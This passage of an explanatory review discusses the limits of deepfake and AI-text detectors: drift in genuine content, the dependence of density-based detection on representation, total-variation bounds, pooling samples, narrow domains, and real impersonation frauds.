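A detector can also be wrong because genuine content no longer resembles the examples it learned from. New cameras process images differently, phones use AI to sharpen pictures, and people fall ill and grow older. A small drift can cause many false alarms. Suppose genuine scores follow a bell curve and the threshold wrongly flags 5% of them. If a change in the person's manner moves the scores one standard deviation in the suspicious direction, the detector flags 26% of genuine items. A shift of two standard deviations raises that to 64%.

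Agarwal and colleagues saw something like this when Obama moved from formal addresses to interviews. Published tests on illness, ageing or weight loss are hard to find. If detectors such as MOTIF rely mostly on the shape of the face, as their designers' experiments suggest, a change in weight could affect them more than a change in manner.

Refreshing the reference set with new recordings would correct the drift, but it could also let fakes into the set. The builder has to decide which new recordings are genuine, and the detector is little help because it tends to reject genuine recordings that differ from the older ones. Unusual but genuine medical scans are often the important ones, since a rare disease can look like tampering.

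The best-documented false alarms of this kind come from general tools. Full Fact (2026) found that a Google detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, which the politicians denied. Google then updated the tool. The finding depends on the politicians' word, and they may not know what their phones' software did to the pictures. Boisvert (2026), in *False Positives from AI Detection Tools Threaten the Indie Musicians*, reports that mistakes by AI-music detectors are hurting independent musicians.

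Someone caught on a genuine recording can claim it is a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. A detector that often flags genuine recordings would make that claim easier to believe.

An authorised avatar is neither clearly real nor clearly fake. If a politician approves a synthetic double to deliver a message, a detector that flags the video is right that it is synthetic, because nobody recorded the politician saying the words. But viewers can't tell from the flag whether the politician agreed to it.

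### Density depends on how the data are represented

Many anomaly detectors, including the flow model of Yuan and colleagues, estimate a probability density, which measures how closely genuine items cluster around each point, and flag items where the density is low. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) show that these detectors can fail even with a perfect estimate, because density depends on how one chooses to represent the data.

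Suppose that the brightness *x* of genuine pixels lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2*x*, so bright pixels are more common than dark ones. A camera could store *x*² or *x*⁴ instead of *x* without losing any information, since anyone can calculate *x* back. But the new scale squeezes some values together and spreads others apart. Where it spreads them apart, the same pixels occupy more room and the density falls. For a new representation *f*(*x*), the rule is

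new density = old density / |*f*′(*x*)|,

where *f*′ is the slope of *f*, which measures the local stretching. The table applies this rule to one medium-dark pixel and one white pixel.

| What the camera stores | Density at *x* = 0.5 | Density at *x* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *x* | 1 | 2 |
| *x*² | 1 | 1 |
| *x*⁴ | 2 | 0.5 |

The pixels are the same in every row, but a detector that flags low density would score the darker pixel as more suspicious in the first row and the white one as more suspicious in the third, and would give both the same score in the second.

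Le Lan and Dinh prove that for nearly any scores assigned to the items, some reversible change of representation makes the density equal to those scores. Even if the data must follow a standard bell curve before and after the change, in two or more dimensions some reversible change always swaps the densities of a typical item and an anomaly. So the flow model's mapping of photographs to a bell curve does not guarantee that fakes end up in the tails.

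They also built an image in which a density-based detector and a person would pick out different pixels as odd. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but its densities fit a share of 1/1001.) A person would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels cover a range of values a thousand times larger than the white ones do, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey pixels have a density of 0.0001, so the detector would flag only those.

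One remedy is to divide the density of genuine items by the density of a background distribution. Both change by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. With a uniform background in the brightness example, the ratio is 1 for the medium-dark pixel and 2 for the white one in all three rows. But the background is a guess about what anomalies look like. Yuan and colleagues made such a guess when they used damaged photographs to fix their model, and a two-class detector bases its guess on known fakes. A one-class detector can avoid learning from fakes only because its assumptions are built into the choice of measurements.

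Le Lan and Dinh warn that bad actors could use their construction to manipulate detectors. That seems a minor danger for fake content, because a forger controls the fake but not the representation in which the defender stores it. Accidental changes are more likely. The paper notes that manufacturers tune cameras for particular tasks and that high-dynamic-range processing alters images, so a new camera may change the density of every picture it takes. The theorem also does not imply that narrow detectors must fail. The correlations in the Obama model were chosen deliberately, based on knowledge of how people talk, and the detector depends heavily on that choice.

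### How different genuine and fake content are

Sadasivan and colleagues give a limit on how well any detector can perform. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between genuine and fake content, which is the largest difference between an event's probability in one and its probability in the other. If 45% of human posts and 55% of machine posts contain a certain phrase, and the posts are otherwise alike, TV is 0.1. TV is 0 when fakes are statistically identical to genuine items and 1 when the two never overlap.

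"The detector flags this item" is itself an event. A detector with a false positive rate *f* can therefore catch at most a share *f* + TV of the fakes, and never more than all of them. The area under that limit is the highest possible AUC:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.5, the bound is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible detector would catch at most 51% of fakes when TV = 0.5 and 11% when TV = 0.1. Catching 90% would require a TV of at least 0.89.

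The theorem does not give the size of TV for real content. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as language models improve. They estimated it between web text and the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and found that it was smaller for larger models. To make the estimate possible, they sorted the vocabulary into five groups, which can only make TV look smaller than it is.

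The inequality also implies that if any detector works well, the distance must be large. Pangram's low error rates in the comparison by Jabarian and Imas imply that TV was about 0.97 or more for those passages, allowing for sampling error. Ordinary machine writing in 2025 was therefore still very far from human writing, much further than readers might expect from how natural it seems.

A forger can edit a fake after making it to bring it closer to genuine work. When Sadasivan and colleagues repeatedly paraphrased machine text, the share caught by a detector of watermarks (hidden patterns in a model's choice of words) fell from 99.3% to 9.7% at a false positive rate of 1%. Readers rated most of the paraphrases highly for preserving the content.

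### Many samples from one source

The bound applies to a single item. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a defender often has many items from one source, such as all the posts of a suspected bot. In the phrase example, a single post gives an AUC of only 0.55. Among 100 independent posts, a human account would use the phrase in about 45 and a bot in about 55, each with a standard deviation of about five. Counting the posts that contain the phrase then gives an AUC of about 0.92, and with 400 posts it is above 0.99.

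In general, the number of samples needed to reach an AUC of *A* grows in proportion to

(1/TV²) · log(1/(1 − *A*)).

If the total variation (TV) distance is ten times smaller, the defender needs a hundred times as many samples. Detection stays possible as long as TV is not exactly zero, but the number of samples needed can become impractically large. Sentences on the same topic depend on each other, so they provide less evidence than independent ones, and the paper's second theorem raises the required number of samples to account for this.

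In their experiment, giving a simple classifier two passages from the same kind of source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores followed bell curves, doubling the independent evidence would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably helped. Longer texts were also easier to detect in their tests, with and without paraphrasing.

Pooling many samples from one source works well for detecting bot accounts. It helps little when a teacher has one essay or a newsroom has one clip of a president, although a long video can be split into several clips. This is probably part of why the Obama detector did better on whole segments than on ten-second clips. A forger can also mix human and machine posts in one account, which makes it harder to distinguish from a human account.

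### Whether a narrow domain helps

Sadasivan and colleagues state that their bound also covers one person's writing and a model that an adversary has trained to mimic that person. The bound therefore still applies in a narrow domain, but narrowing the domain can change the distance between genuine and fake content. Suppose that one politician smiles in 80% of clips and another in 20%, and that a generator makes everyone smile in 50%. If the two politicians' clips are pooled equally, smiles are as common in genuine clips as in fake ones, so the distance is 0 for a detector that measures only smiles. With a separate detector for each politician, the distance is 0.3.

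This holds generally when genuine and fake items come from the same mix of domains. The average distance within domains is at least as large as the distance for the mixture, so separating the domains cannot hurt the defender on average if the generator stays the same. But the forger can fit the generator to the first politician. If the fakes then show that politician smiling in 80% of clips, the distance is 0 again.

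Narrowing the domain gives the defender an advantage over general-purpose generators, but a forger who trains a generator on the same person or sensor can reduce or eliminate that advantage, depending on how well the generator fits. A narrow class needs fewer examples to imitate as well as to model, and for a public figure both sides have the same footage. The infrared detectors caught nearly all the fakes from generators trained on Sentinel-2 images, which suggests that such training is not always enough, although nobody had tuned those generators to evade detection.

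### Frauds that people noticed

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) argue in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* that detecting a fake is a different task from preventing a deception. The researchers, from the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, focus on live impersonation, where a caller poses as a manager and asks for money. Even a perfect detector cannot prevent this fraud if its warning arrives after the transfer or the employee ignores it.

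Known cases partly support them. Help Net Security's *Deepfake detection is losing ground to generative models* recounts three from an earlier version of the paper, none of which involved automated forensics. In 2019, fraudsters cloned a chief executive's voice and got an executive at a UK energy company to send €220,000 to a supplier in Hungary; a follow-up call raised suspicion. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.5 million after a video meeting with several synthetic colleagues. The firm discovered the fraud weeks later when it reconciled its accounts. In the third case, someone impersonating a Ferrari executive failed because the recipient asked a personal question that only the real man could answer.

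People noticed the first two frauds only after the money had gone, so the attempt on Ferrari is the only one of the three that anyone prevented. The cases are also few and well publicised, and a call that software had blocked would not have made the news. In a more encouraging fourth case, from Japan in 2026, a job applicant suspected of using a deepfake withdrew when the employer asked them to come in person.

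Context helped in these cases, but people are bad at judging the recording itself. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) notes that inattentive listeners recognise synthetic speech at close to chance, and *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 56 studies that found human detection of deepfakes too inconsistent to rely on.

Political fakes followed a similar pattern. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) finds that journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users identified most deepfakes in the 2024 elections, rather than detection software. Of 389 papers on detecting a particular kind of fake, 71% dealt with videos of public figures. Raza found almost none on live scams or on intimate images that people make of classmates and acquaintances, where much of the harm has occurred. This matters for narrow detectors because a model that needs hours of footage is much better suited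 to protecting a president than a schoolchild.

Ho and colleagues propose judging a defence by the share of attacks it stops before the victim acts and the share of legitimate calls it leaves alone. Because attacks are rare, even a good defence would interrupt many more honest callers than attackers. Checking only requests for large payments would improve that ratio, because attacks are more common among them.

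The researchers also suggest looking for warning signs in the conversation, such as a request outside the caller's authority, evasive answers and mounting pressure. This is also anomaly detection, but it models ordinary business conduct, which a patient fraudster could imitate too. Help Net Security reports that the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who mimics a normal interaction leaves no signal. They have not yet tested whether people can label these signs reliably or whether checking for them prevents more fraud than media forensics alone.

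Calling back on a known number doesn't depend on how normal the conversation seemed. A phone fraudster doesn't control who answers the second call, whereas the intruder in Wagner and Soto's attack controlled every event the detector registered.
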